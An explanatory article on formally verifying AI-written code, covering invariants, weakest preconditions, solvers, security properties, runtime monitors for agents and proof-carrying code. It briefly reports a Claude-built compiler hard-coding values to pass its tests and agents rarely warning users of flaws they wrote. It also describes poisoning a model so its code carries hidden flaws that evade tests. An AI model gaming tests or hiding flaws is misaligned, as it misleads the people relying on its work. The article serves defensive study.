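# Formal verification of AI-written code: proving that it is safe to run, and keeping the proof through self-improvement

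## What does it mean to prove that AI-written code is safe?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every case the proof covers. Computer scientists have argued for it since the 1960s, but for most of that time it was too expensive for ordinary software. Metz reports in the New York Times that experts need years to verify software by hand. AI systems now write a large share of new code and have also begun to write proofs.

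In this field, a program is "safe" if it meets a written specification. For example, a proof can establish that a program never writes outside its memory buffers, or that it never opens a connection to a host that isn't on a given list. Without a specification, "this program is safe" is not yet a mathematical statement, so nobody can prove it.

### Testing and proof

Testing a function means running it on some inputs and checking the results. A function of two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made a similar calculation for a computer at his own university. Its circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers had to handle $2^{54}$ pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000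 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is a little too strong if taken literally, because trying every input amounts to a proof when the set of inputs is small. This is feasible for a function of a single byte, which has 256 inputs, but most functions that matter have far too many inputs to try.

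Dijkstra's way out was to stop treating the program as a black box and to reason from its text. One of his examples has two lines:

    dd := dd / 2
    if dd ≤ r then r := r - dd

If 0 ≤ r < dd holds before these lines run, it holds again afterwards. Halving dd leaves 0 ≤ r < 2·dd. If dd ≤ r, the second line subtracts dd from r, which brings r back below dd. Otherwise, r is already below dd and the second line does nothing. This argument covers every value of r and dd without testing any of them. A statement that every step preserves in this way is an **invariant**. If an invariant holds before a loop starts and each pass preserves it, it holds after any number of passes, which is what lets proofs handle loops.

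The argument holds only if the halving is exact. It can fail with whole numbers, where halving rounds down. If dd = 5 and r = 4 at the start, dd becomes 2 and r becomes 2, so r < dd is false. A tester who tried only even values of dd would miss this. Someone writing out the proof for whole numbers would find that the first step fails, because r < 2·dd no longer follows, and would have to add the requirement that dd is even.

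### The working vocabulary

That extra requirement is a **precondition**, something that must hold before a piece of code runs. A **postcondition** (here, 0 ≤ r < dd) is something that must hold when the code ends, provided the precondition was met. A **specification** states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must or must not do, and it often consists of preconditions and postconditions.

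*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a larger example. A colleague of de Moura had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove a theorem about the result. De Moura created Lean, so he is an interested party. The theorem is that compressing any data shorter than $1024^3$ bytes, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The size limit is the precondition and the recovery of the data is the postcondition. According to de Moura, the limit is a by-product of how the AI built the proof and has nothing to do with compression. The theorem applies to the new Lean version, not to the C library that most computers run. It also covers only archives that the matching compressor produced, so it excludes maliciously malformed archives, which are an obvious way to attack a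 decompressor.

Most proofs rely on two kinds of tool. An **SMT solver** automatically decides whether many kinds of logical formula can be satisfied. For example, a line of C might reserve memory for n four-byte integers by requesting 4 × n bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product wraps around at $2^{32}$, so a useful formula to test is whether the wrapped product can be smaller than n. The solver Z3 can find that the formula is satisfiable and return an example of the bug, such as n = $2^{30}+1$, for which the program reserves four bytes and then writes about a billion integers. If the program first checks that n is at most $2^{30}-1$, the formula with that condition added is unsatisfiable, which proves that no such n exists.

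A **proof assistant** is a system in which people or programs write proofs for a machine to check. Lean is one, and it can handle statements like the zlib theorem that are too complex for a solver to settle alone. The **proof kernel** is the small part of the system that accepts or rejects each proof. It would reject a proof that derived r < dd from r < 2·dd alone. Kernels are small enough (a few thousand lines, according to de Moura) for people to read in full and reimplement from scratch. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent versions, in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and notes that disagreement between them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

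The **trusted computing base** is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but has no proof itself. For the zlib theorem, it includes the kernel. When someone runs the program, it also includes the compiler that turns Lean into machine code and the processor that executes it. A compiler bug could make the running program wrong even though the theorem is true.

### Verifying code, verifying networks, and using AI to verify

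People use "AI verification" for at least three different activities, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

Verifying AI-written code means proving properties of an ordinary program, in Python or C for example, after the AI has finished writing it. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) describes a tool that translates AI-generated Python into a language built for verification and passes the result, with a specification, to automatic provers.

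Verifying a neural network means proving things about the trained model, whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers. A typical goal is to prove that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns to it. The methods and obstacles differ from those in verifying a program, and a proof about a program that a model wrote does not prove anything about the model.

AI can also be used to verify existing human-written code, in which case it supplies the proof rather than the program. Metz reports that several start-ups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to do this, but that someone must first write down how each application should behave.

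A model can write both a program and the proof about it. *Provably Safe AI* uses the word "vericoding" for an arrangement in which a human writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker checks whether the proof is valid.

### Why an AI author changes the problem

Programs written by people have bugs too, and the logic of a proof is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But who wrote the code affects how well the alternatives to proof work.

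The most obvious difference between AI-written and human-written code is volume. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Google that agents generate 75 per cent of its new code, and a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68 per cent used coding agents daily. Human reading speed has not kept up. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that if agents write code and people review it, the queue grows with every gain in output until review becomes a formality under time pressure. It proposes review by other agents and does not mention proof. Small error rates also matter more at scale. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability roughly $p^N$. With p = 0.999 and a thousand components, that is about 37 per cent.

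The errors are also hard to see. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java file that imports archives. The model read eleven files for context, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, and wrote a test program that helped it find and fix a bug. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it used the default mode of a parsing library, which lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the library's safe mode. The two modes differ by a few words of code in a file that otherwise works, so a reader has little reason to examine them closely. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) also warns that users may regard AI-generated code as more secure than human code,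 which could make them less suspicious than they should be.

The code's author may also be working against its recipient. De Moura describes an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or compromises the service that delivers the model, to plant subtle flaws in everything it writes. Such an attacker can study the test suite and design bugs that evade it. Code can also be tailored to its tests without bad intent. De Moura says that a C compiler written by Claude agents hard-coded values to satisfy its tests. Any test suite checks only a sample of possible inputs, so an author who knows or guesses the sample can write code that passes the tests but misbehaves on other inputs.

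Proof does better than testing here. Suppose a function of two 64-bit numbers is correct except on one secret pair. Testers will almost certainly never try that pair. But the statement "for all pairs, the result is correct" is false, and a false statement has no proof in a sound logic, so the author can't submit anything that a correct kernel would accept. The kernel receives only the statement and the proof, so its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote them or why. Proof-carrying code, a scheme in which an untrusted author delivers the proof along with the program, relies on this fact. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either, though a human did review the specifications. The researchers accepted the results only because a proof assistant or a verified checker did. De Moura goes further and writes that "a proof cannot be gamed",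 but this holds only for the statement proved, and only if somebody has chosen the right statement.

### How often is AI-written code vulnerable?

The need for proof depends on how often AI-written code is insecure, which Blain and Noiseux measured in *Broken by Default* (April 2026). They wrote 500 prompts, 100 in each of five areas of security weakness, and gave them to seven models, which produced 3,500 programs. In one prompt, they asked for a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. They then checked each program with a tool called COBALT, which searches the code for suspicious patterns and, where it can, turns them into formulas that it passes to the Z3 solver.

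On average, COBALT flagged 55.8 per cent of the programs, ranging from 48.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o. The rate was 87 per cent for integer arithmetic, 67 for memory allocation, 56 for input handling, 44 for authentication and 25 for cryptography. The overall figure is the mean of those five rates, so a different mix of prompts would have changed it considerably. Because all the prompts were security-sensitive by design, 55.8 per cent is not an estimate of the rate for AI-written code in general.

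Blain and Noiseux used the solver to find bugs, although their subtitle calls the work a "formal verification study". When COBALT passed a program as clean, the tool had found nothing, but nobody had proved the program safe. Of the roughly 1,950 flagged programs, 1,055 had a witness from the solver, and the others were flagged on pattern matches alone. Some witnesses may describe faults that would not occur in practice, because COBALT treats n as a 32-bit number that could take any value, with arithmetic that wraps at 32 bits. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, C does the multiplication in this example in 64 bits, where a 32-bit n cannot make it wrap.

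Running the code would settle such doubts, but the authors did this for only seven findings, which they picked themselves. They confirmed six: four memory faults, a cracked password hash and a working database attack. In the seventh, the Python runtime blocked the exploit. The authors also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, the tool they used to assess the code. They report that standard analysis tools missed 97.8 per cent of the solver-backed findings on a smaller set of programs, and they attribute this to weaknesses in those tools. Without an independent check on COBALT, though, the disagreement could be partly due to COBALT flagging too much.

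Newer and stronger evidence supports the general worry. Wu and colleagues tested six more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and judged the code by attacking the running program. The models produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attacks for only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent. These tasks too come from places where programmers had made mistakes, so the rates again apply to code that is difficult to get right.

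Asking for secure code now seems to help, though not enough. Blain and Noiseux tried it with five models on a smaller set of 50 prompts, and the mean vulnerability rate fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. They dismiss that improvement as noise and call security instructions insufficient, but their result looks out of date. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to every task, the share of working and secure code rose by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models they reran. The best of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, still reached only 46.2 per cent.

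The other much-quoted result concerns models reviewing their own code. Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs for which the solver had produced a witness, all from the 50-prompt set, and asked the model that wrote each one to look for security flaws in it. The models recognised the code as vulnerable in 70 cases, or 78.7 per cent. Blain and Noiseux compare this with the 55.8 per cent rate from the main experiment, but that figure comes from different prompts and a partly different set of models. The reviewers also saw only flawed code, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent.

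Sun and colleagues used a stricter test and found much the same gap. They counted a review as successful only if the agent named the specific memory bug that an actual exploit had triggered, and three current agents did so in 64.2 to 75.8 per cent of cases. The agents seldom reported the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user at the end of its work in 11.8 per cent of vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A second review by the same model therefore takes little effort and is worth having, but on these figures it would miss roughly 21 to 36 per cent of the flaws.

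## Which kinds of misbehaviour can a proof rule out?

A proof covers only the statement proved, so the security it can provide depends on which kinds of misbehaviour people can define precisely. Some exploits can be defined in a one-line formula. Others can be defined only after someone decides what an attacker can measure, and a few have no definition that experts agree on.

### Runs as sequences of events

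The formal definitions model a run of a program as a sequence of events, such as reading a file, writing to memory or opening a connection. Here $t$ is a run and $t[i]$ is its $i$-th event. A **property** is the set of runs that count as acceptable, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this definition with program states in place of events, and makes runs that end infinite by repeating their final state.

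A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation is complete at some identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, where $t[..i]$ is the run up to event $i$ and $u$ is any continuation:

$$t \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall u:\ t[..i]\,u \notin P$$

"Never write outside a buffer" is a safety property. So is "never print the letter e", because in the technical sense of the term, the forbidden behaviour need not be dangerous.

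A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. Whatever a run has done so far, some continuation satisfies the property. In the example, an hour without an answer isn't a violation, because the answer could still come.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, the correctness of a sorting program splits into "if it ends, the output is right" (safety) and "it ends" (liveness). An invariant, like the one in Dijkstra's division example, is enough to prove the safety part. To prove the liveness part, the prover looks for a quantity that shrinks with every pass of the loop and can't shrink forever, such as the number of items still to sort.

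### Some policies as formulas

Take the policy "no unauthorised network connection". Let $A$ be a list of allowed pairs of host and port, where a port is a number that selects one service on a host. A program $p$ satisfies the policy if

$$\forall t \in \mathrm{Runs}(p)\ \ \forall i:\ \ t[i] = \mathrm{connect}(h, q) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, q) \in A$$

The property requires every connect event in every run to name a host and port on the list. If the list holds only the payroll server on port 443, a connection to port 22 on the same server is a violation. This is a safety property because the first forbidden connection violates it, whatever the program does afterwards.

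The formula covers only what counts as a connect event. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of sending must include them all. For example, looking up a host's address sends the host's name across the network, so a program could leak data by looking up names that contain it. If lookups aren't events in the model, a program that leaks data this way can still satisfy the formula.

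Memory safety has the same shape. Every read or write must fall inside a block of memory that the program has reserved and not yet released. It isn't enough for the bytes to lie in *some* reserved block, because an overflow often lands in the neighbouring one. So the event has to record which block the pointer came from:

$$t[i] = \mathrm{access}(b, a, n) \;\Rightarrow\; b \text{ is live at } i \ \text{ and }\ [a, a+n) \subseteq b$$

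Here $b$ is the block, $a$ is the address and $n$ is the number of bytes. The C program in the previous section reserved four bytes and then wrote roughly a billion integers, so its second write violates this condition.

The simplest file-access policy requires every open event to name a file and a mode (read or write) on an allowed list. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a more general version, in which a table records who has which rights to what. The rights that an operation needs at step $i$ must already be in the table at step $i-1$, so no operation can authorise itself.

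Termination within a bound means that the run ends by its $N$th event. This is a safety property, because a run that has produced $N$ events without ending has already violated it. Termination without a bound is a liveness property.

Policies can also depend on the order of events. Clarkson and Schneider's example is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file:

$$\neg\,\exists\, i < j:\ \mathrm{fileRead}(t[i]) \wedge \mathrm{networkWrite}(t[j])$$

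Recent tools for AI agents use policies of this type. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can deny network communication after access to sensitive local data, even if the agent may do either one alone. *Tether* (2026) includes a policy against uploading any file that the agent copied from one particular data file and hasn't rewritten since. The choice of events affects which policies can be stated exactly. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, *Tether*'s policy can refer to those events directly. With a general command line, each event is a string of text, and the policy only approximates the same intent.

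### What monitors can enforce, and what proofs can add

A runtime monitor watches a program and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Schneider argued that such a monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties, because any policy it enforces must meet three conditions that together make it a safety property. The monitor has access only to the current run, so the policy must accept or reject each run on its own. The monitor can't predict later events, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if those events would have put things right. And if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many events.

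The monitor for "no sending after a file read" has only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it allows everything except sending.

However, monitors can't enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait may still exceed ten seconds. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is counted in the program's own steps instead of seconds, because stopping the program also stops the count.

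*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to gates that approve or block each tool call of an AI agent. Assuming that its checks on each call return exact answers, a gate can enforce only safety properties whose bookkeeping it can carry out. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", for example. The confirmation may never come if the gate lets an irreversible payment through, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that might have confirmed it.

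These limits don't apply to proofs. Schneider leaves compilers and theorem provers out of his class because they work from the program's text and can reason about all of its runs at once. Before a particular program makes any payments, a proof can show that the program will confirm every one. Schneider notes that if a proof of the policy exists, the program needs no monitor for it. Proofs have different limits, which come from undecidability.

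Another weakness of safety properties is that a program can satisfy them by doing nothing. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may take no action other than delivering the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing complies with this policy. Similarly, a program that exits immediately satisfies the network policy and the memory policy. To show that code is useful as well as harmless, someone also has to prove that it does its job.

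### Why secrecy takes two runs

Suppose a program receives a secret bit $h$ and publishes one bit. Program A publishes $h$, and program B always publishes 1. When $h = 1$, both publish 1, so their runs look the same, even though A leaks the secret and B doesn't. The difference appears only in a second run with $h = 0$, where A publishes 0 and B still publishes 1.

So no set of acceptable runs can capture "leaks no secret". The set would have to include the run "$h = 1$, publish 1", because B produces it and leaks nothing, and the run "$h = 0$, publish 0", because a program that always publishes 0 leaks nothing either. But these are the only two runs of program A, so A would pass even though it publishes the secret.

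The standard definition therefore compares runs. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a computer with several users who issue commands. A group $G$ does not interfere with a user $u$ if, for every sequence of commands $w$, deleting all of $G$'s commands from $w$ leaves what $u$ sees unchanged. For a program with secret and public inputs, a common form of **noninterference** says that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs:

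$$\forall t, t' \in \mathrm{Runs}(p):\ \ \mathrm{in}_{\mathrm{pub}}(t) = \mathrm{in}_{\mathrm{pub}}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}_{\mathrm{pub}}(t) = \mathrm{out}_{\mathrm{pub}}(t')$$

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a program's whole set of runs a **hyperproperty**. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives robustness as another example. The neural-network goal mentioned earlier, that no small change to an image alters its label, also involves comparing two runs.

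Ordinary proof tools can still handle noninterference, by means of a trick called self-composition. The prover writes the program out twice, renames every variable in the second copy, and proves an ordinary safety property of the combined program: if the public variables match at the start, they match at the end. For program B, the combined program is

    out := 1
    out' := 1

and out = out' is obvious. For program A it is

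    out := h
    out' := h'

and the proof fails for h = 0 and h' = 1, which are the two secrets that an observer could tell apart. Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version. If at most $k$ runs are always enough to exhibit a violation, verifying the policy reduces to verifying a safety property of $k$ copies. An example is a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never, across all its runs, output all of them. They had no complete method for policies where no fixed $k$ is enough.

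Testing a program with both values of a secret is a weaker substitute for proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares everything a program publishes for the two values of a secret bit. If the two runs have published different lines in the same position, the program certainly leaks the bit. But if one run has published five lines and the other four, the second may still publish a fifth, and no amount of waiting rules that out.

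Filling in the details of a design can also break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are the same for either secret, so the system satisfies a policy that restricts only what is possible. If a programmer then makes it always output the secret, the system leaks, even though the change only removed possible runs. Removing runs never breaks a property of single runs. The two-run form of noninterference above also avoids the problem, because it rejects the original system, in which two runs with the same public inputs can give different outputs.

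The two-run form is too strict for much real software, though. A login page has to reveal whether a guess at the password was right, so its reply depends on a secret. A usable policy must specify which information may get out. People disagree about how to do this, and Clarkson and Schneider note that no definition of information-flow policy is universally accepted.

This matters for exfiltration, the theft of data by sending it out. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Formal verification of security properties, with unauthorised exfiltration as the example, came ninth in importance. The network policy restricts only the destination, so an agent that posts a customer database to an allowed host complies with it. Ruling this out requires a property that limits what the messages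 may depend on. A monitor can partly prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on all sending after a file read, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

### Exploits against properties

The table sorts common exploits by whether a formal statement exists that would rule them out.

| Exploit | What a proof would have to show | Kind of property | Status of the statement |
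|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, use of released memory | Every access stays inside the live block its pointer came from | Safety | Accepted |
| Injection | Outside input fills only the places meant for data | Safety, if events record where text came from | Accepted in outline; details vary |
| Privilege escalation | Every operation, including the granting of rights, needs a right already held | Safety | Accepted |
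| Unauthorised connection | Every connect event names a listed host and port | Safety | Accepted, given a full list of ways to connect |
| Leak through outputs | Public outputs don't depend on secrets | Two runs | Accepted core; disputed exceptions |
| Timing leak | The same, with timing among the outputs | Two runs | Relative to a model of what an observer can measure |
| Denial of service | Every request gets an answer within a bound | Safety | Relative to a model of cost and load |
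| Deceiving a user | No agreed statement | None | None |
| Causing harm | No agreed statement | None | None |

Injection means supplying data that a program treats as instructions. Suppose a program builds a database query by pasting a name between quotation marks. If a visitor enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the quotation mark after x ends the name early and the rest becomes a condition that is always true, so the query returns every record. Formally, the visitor's text must lie entirely within one data value when the database parses the query. The flaw in the Java archive importer in the previous section was similar, because the uploaded file could determine what kinds of object the program created. A policy requiring every create event to involve a kind on an allowed list would exclude it.

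A policy that checks operations against a table of rights cannot prevent privilege escalation if the program can first add a right to the table. Schneider's version therefore also covers changes to the table, and lets only someone with control of an object grant or remove rights to it.

Whether a proof can rule out timing leaks depends on the model, because a definition of secrecy covers only the outputs it mentions. Goguen and Meseguer assume that one function describes everything the system shows its users. They note that users may learn things in other ways, but don't try to describe them. Pérez-Acle's definition explicitly excludes timing. A program that publishes the same report after one second for one secret and after one hour for the other would satisfy it, even though anyone who timed the program could learn the secret.

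Adding time to the events fixes this example, but we must then decide how to model time. Instead of modelling it directly, cryptographic programmers often require that secrets affect neither the path the program takes through its code nor the memory addresses it uses. Code that meets this requirement can still leak secrets on a processor where multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others.

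For denial of service, a bound on the number of steps a program takes can be stated precisely, but users experience delay in seconds, and converting steps to seconds depends on the machine and on what else it is running. Clarkson and Schneider show that "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. If an attacker floods the network in front of the server, users' requests never reach the program, so no proof about the program can prevent the outage.

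Deception is hard to rule out by proof because a run records the characters on the screen, not what the user comes to believe. Parts of the problem can be stated formally. For example, "the price displayed equals the price charged" is a safety property, and a proof of it would rule out one kind of fraud. But a true statement can still mislead some readers. Ray's example of an email and payments assistant shows that even rules that aren't about deception can be hard to state exactly. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is exact, and so is a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws permission. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" isn't exact, because someone or something must decide whether a text contains personal information, and any real judge will sometimes be wrong. Ray can offer only statistical guarantees for that rule.

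Harm is harder still, because it may occur long after the run and far from the machine. Pérez-Acle points to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where the first law forbids injuring a human being and the plots depend on what counts as harm and on remote consequences. A program proved to have every accepted property in the table could still send dangerous medical advice to an allowed host.

Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of securing a system into four stages: finding out what the people concerned need, expressing it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. Nobody has yet expressed a requirement that rules out deception or harm in a formal way that others accept, so a proof checker's kernel has no statement to check.

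## How can an untrusted author's program be proved safe before it runs?

Memory safety has an accepted formal statement, so it is a convenient property for showing how such a proof works. Suppose an AI system writes a routine that copies n bytes from a network packet into a 64-byte buffer, where n is a 16-bit number that the routine reads from the packet itself:

    i := 0
    while i < n do
        buf[i] := pkt[i]
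        i := i + 1

Whoever sent the packet chose n, so it can be anything from 0 to 65,535. The buffer's positions run from 0 to 63. If n = 65, the last pass of the loop writes to position 64, one byte past the end. With a larger n, an attacker can overwrite whatever the program stores after the buffer. (The loop can also read past the end of a short packet. The proof for reads has the same shape, so the example covers only writes.)

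### Computing what has to be true

Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra developed the standard method between 1967 and 1975. It starts from what should hold at the end of the code and works backwards to what must hold at the beginning. The **weakest precondition** of a piece of code $s$ for a condition $Q$, written $wp(s, Q)$, is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that $s$ obeys the policy and that $Q$ holds when $s$ ends. A stricter condition, such as n = 0, would also make the copy safe, but it would exclude every useful packet.

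For an assignment, the rule is substitution:

$$wp(x := e,\ Q) \;=\; Q[x \leftarrow e]$$

The right-hand side means $Q$ with $e$ in place of every $x$. For example, if i ≤ n must hold after `i := i + 1`, then i + 1 ≤ n must hold before it.

For two statements in sequence, take the later one first and feed the result to the earlier one:

$$wp(s_1; s_2,\ Q) \;=\; wp(s_1,\ wp(s_2, Q))$$

For a branch, each side has to work in the cases that lead to it:

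$$wp(\text{if } b \text{ then } s_1 \text{ else } s_2,\ Q) \;=\; (b \Rightarrow wp(s_1, Q)) \wedge (\neg b \Rightarrow wp(s_2, Q))$$

The safety policy enters through the rule for writing to the buffer, which adds a demand on the position:

$$wp(\mathit{buf}[e] := v,\ Q) \;=\; 0 \le e < 64 \ \wedge\ Q[\mathit{buf} \leftarrow \mathit{upd}(\mathit{buf}, e, v)]$$

Here $\mathit{upd}(\mathit{buf}, e, v)$ is the buffer after position $e$ has received the value $v$.

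Loops need something extra, because nobody knows in advance how many passes there will be. Someone has to supply an invariant $I$. The rule then replaces a loop with test $b$ and body $s$ by three conditions:

- Entry: $I$ holds when the loop starts.
- Step: $I \wedge b \Rightarrow wp(s, I)$, so each pass preserves $I$.
- Exit: $I \wedge \neg b \Rightarrow Q$.

In the copying routine, an obvious invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The entry condition is 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which is true because n is never negative. The policy demands nothing at the end, so $Q$ is simply "true" and the exit condition holds as well. For the step condition, work backwards through the body. The assignment `i := i + 1` requires 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, and the write adds 0 ≤ i < 64. The result, for all i and n, is

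$$0 \le i \le n \,\wedge\, i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < 64 \,\wedge\, 0 \le i+1 \le n$$

This is a **verification condition**, a logical formula that a tool computes from the code and its specification. If the formula is true, the code meets the specification. Most of it is easy to prove, since i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n for whole numbers. But nothing on the left implies i < 64, so when the tool passes the negated formula to an SMT solver, the solver finds it satisfiable and can return i = 64 and n = 65. Larger values of n fail too, but 65 is the smallest, and it corresponds to a packet that somebody could send.

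The repair is a check before the loop:

    if n ≤ 64 then
        i := 0
        while i < n do
            buf[i] := pkt[i]
            i := i + 1

By the branch rule, the loop now only has to be safe when n ≤ 64, and if n is larger the code does nothing. The invariant becomes 0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ n ≤ 64, and the step condition becomes

$$0 \le i \le n \le 64 \,\wedge\, i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < 64 \,\wedge\, 0 \le i+1 \le n \le 64$$

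The conditions i < n and n ≤ 64 imply i < 64, so the solver reports that the negation is unsatisfiable. This proves that the routine's writes are safe for all 65,536 values of n and any packet contents.

The invariant must repeat n ≤ 64 because the step condition can use only what the invariant contains. With the old invariant, the solver would return i = 64 and n = 65 for the repaired code too, although that code never reaches that state. So a counterexample can mean either that the program has a bug or that the invariant is too weak. Some tools reduce this problem by carrying over facts about variables that the loop never changes.

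The same rules can prove properties beyond safety, such as that the routine copies the data correctly. This requires adding a postcondition that, if n ≤ 64, the first n bytes of the buffer match the packet, and adding to the invariant that the first i bytes already match.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates most of this. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains, Dafny computes $wp(s, Q)$, forms the condition $P \Rightarrow wp(s, Q)$ from the stated precondition $P$, and sends it to a solver, typically Z3. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a language model working in Dafny often doesn't need to write a long explicit proof. It still has to write the invariants, so *AxDafny* (2026) separates program synthesis, which produces the code that runs, from proof synthesis, which produces the invariants and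 other annotations. According to *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Amazon's cloud division rewrote and verified its authorization engine in Dafny, and the engine handles a billion calls per second.

### What other methods would do with the same code

A type system classifies the values in a program and rejects code that combines them wrongly. Ordinary types don't record that i is below 64, so Java and the safe part of Rust insert a check before each array access unless the compiler can show it is unnecessary. With n = 65, the original routine would stop with an error at the last write. The check prevents the overflow, but the attacker may still be able to crash the program. *Rex* applies this approach to extensions to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, relying on the language's safety and adding a light runtime system for properties that are hard to establish in advance.

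Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximations of its values, and nobody has to supply an invariant. Using intervals, the analyser computes that n lies in [0, 65535] in the original code. This means i can be as large as 65,534 at the write, so the analyser correctly raises an alarm. In the repaired code, n lies in [0, 64] and the loop test puts i in [0, 63], so the analyser accepts the write.

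However, intervals don't record how variables are related, so they cause false alarms. The Linux kernel uses such an analysis to vet eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program first writes a record of u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. It then writes a second record of at most 800 − u bytes, starting at position u. The second record can't pass byte 800, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the kernel's analysis stores u and 800 − u as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. Their sum is [0, 1600], so the kernel rejects a safe program.

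Bounded model checking looks for a violation in all runs up to a chosen length $k$. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies it to C and Rust code, including code from language models, with AI agents proposing the specifications and a solver checking them. With a limit of 64 passes through the loop, the check misses the buffer overflow in the original routine, because the first bad write comes on pass 65. With a limit of 65, the tool returns a packet that causes the overflow. The repaired routine never makes more than 64 passes, so a check covers every run if it goes that far and confirms that the loop has ended.

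A solver can handle the buffer alone, so interactive proof in a proof assistant such as Lean would be unnecessary effort there. Interactive proof is useful for larger statements, like the zlib theorem. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes another example, in which Claude Code developed a proof in the proof assistant Rocq that one transformation inside a compiler is correct. The researchers gave it a template and high-level guidance, and reviewed the proofs.

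| Method | Automation | False alarms | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification conditions and a solver | High, once someone supplies invariants | When an invariant is too weak or the solver gives up | The stated property, for every input |
| Type system with run-time checks | Full | Few for array accesses, because the check happens at run time | No overflow, but the program may stop midway |
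| Abstract interpretation | Full | Common when safety depends on how variables relate | The properties its approximations can express, for every input |
| Bounded model checking | High, once someone sets the bound and the assumptions | Few, if the assumptions about callers are right | No violation up to the bound |
| Interactive proof | Low, unless an AI writes the proof | None, but a failed attempt settles nothing | Any property someone can state and prove |

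No fully automatic method can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, because the general problem is undecidable. Interval analysis rejects some safe programs, and bounded model checking does not check runs longer than its bound. Methods that depend on invariants or proofs are only partly automatic, but this matters less if an AI system can do the extra work.

### Proof-carrying code

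If the recipient of untrusted code runs one of these tools on it, finding invariants and proofs can take a long time, and the recipient has to trust a large, complicated piece of software. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) leaves the search to the program's author instead. In this scheme, called **proof-carrying code**, the author delivers the program with a proof, or certificate, and the recipient only has to check the proof. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) adds more of the theory and a case study with loops. For the copying routine, the scheme works as follows.

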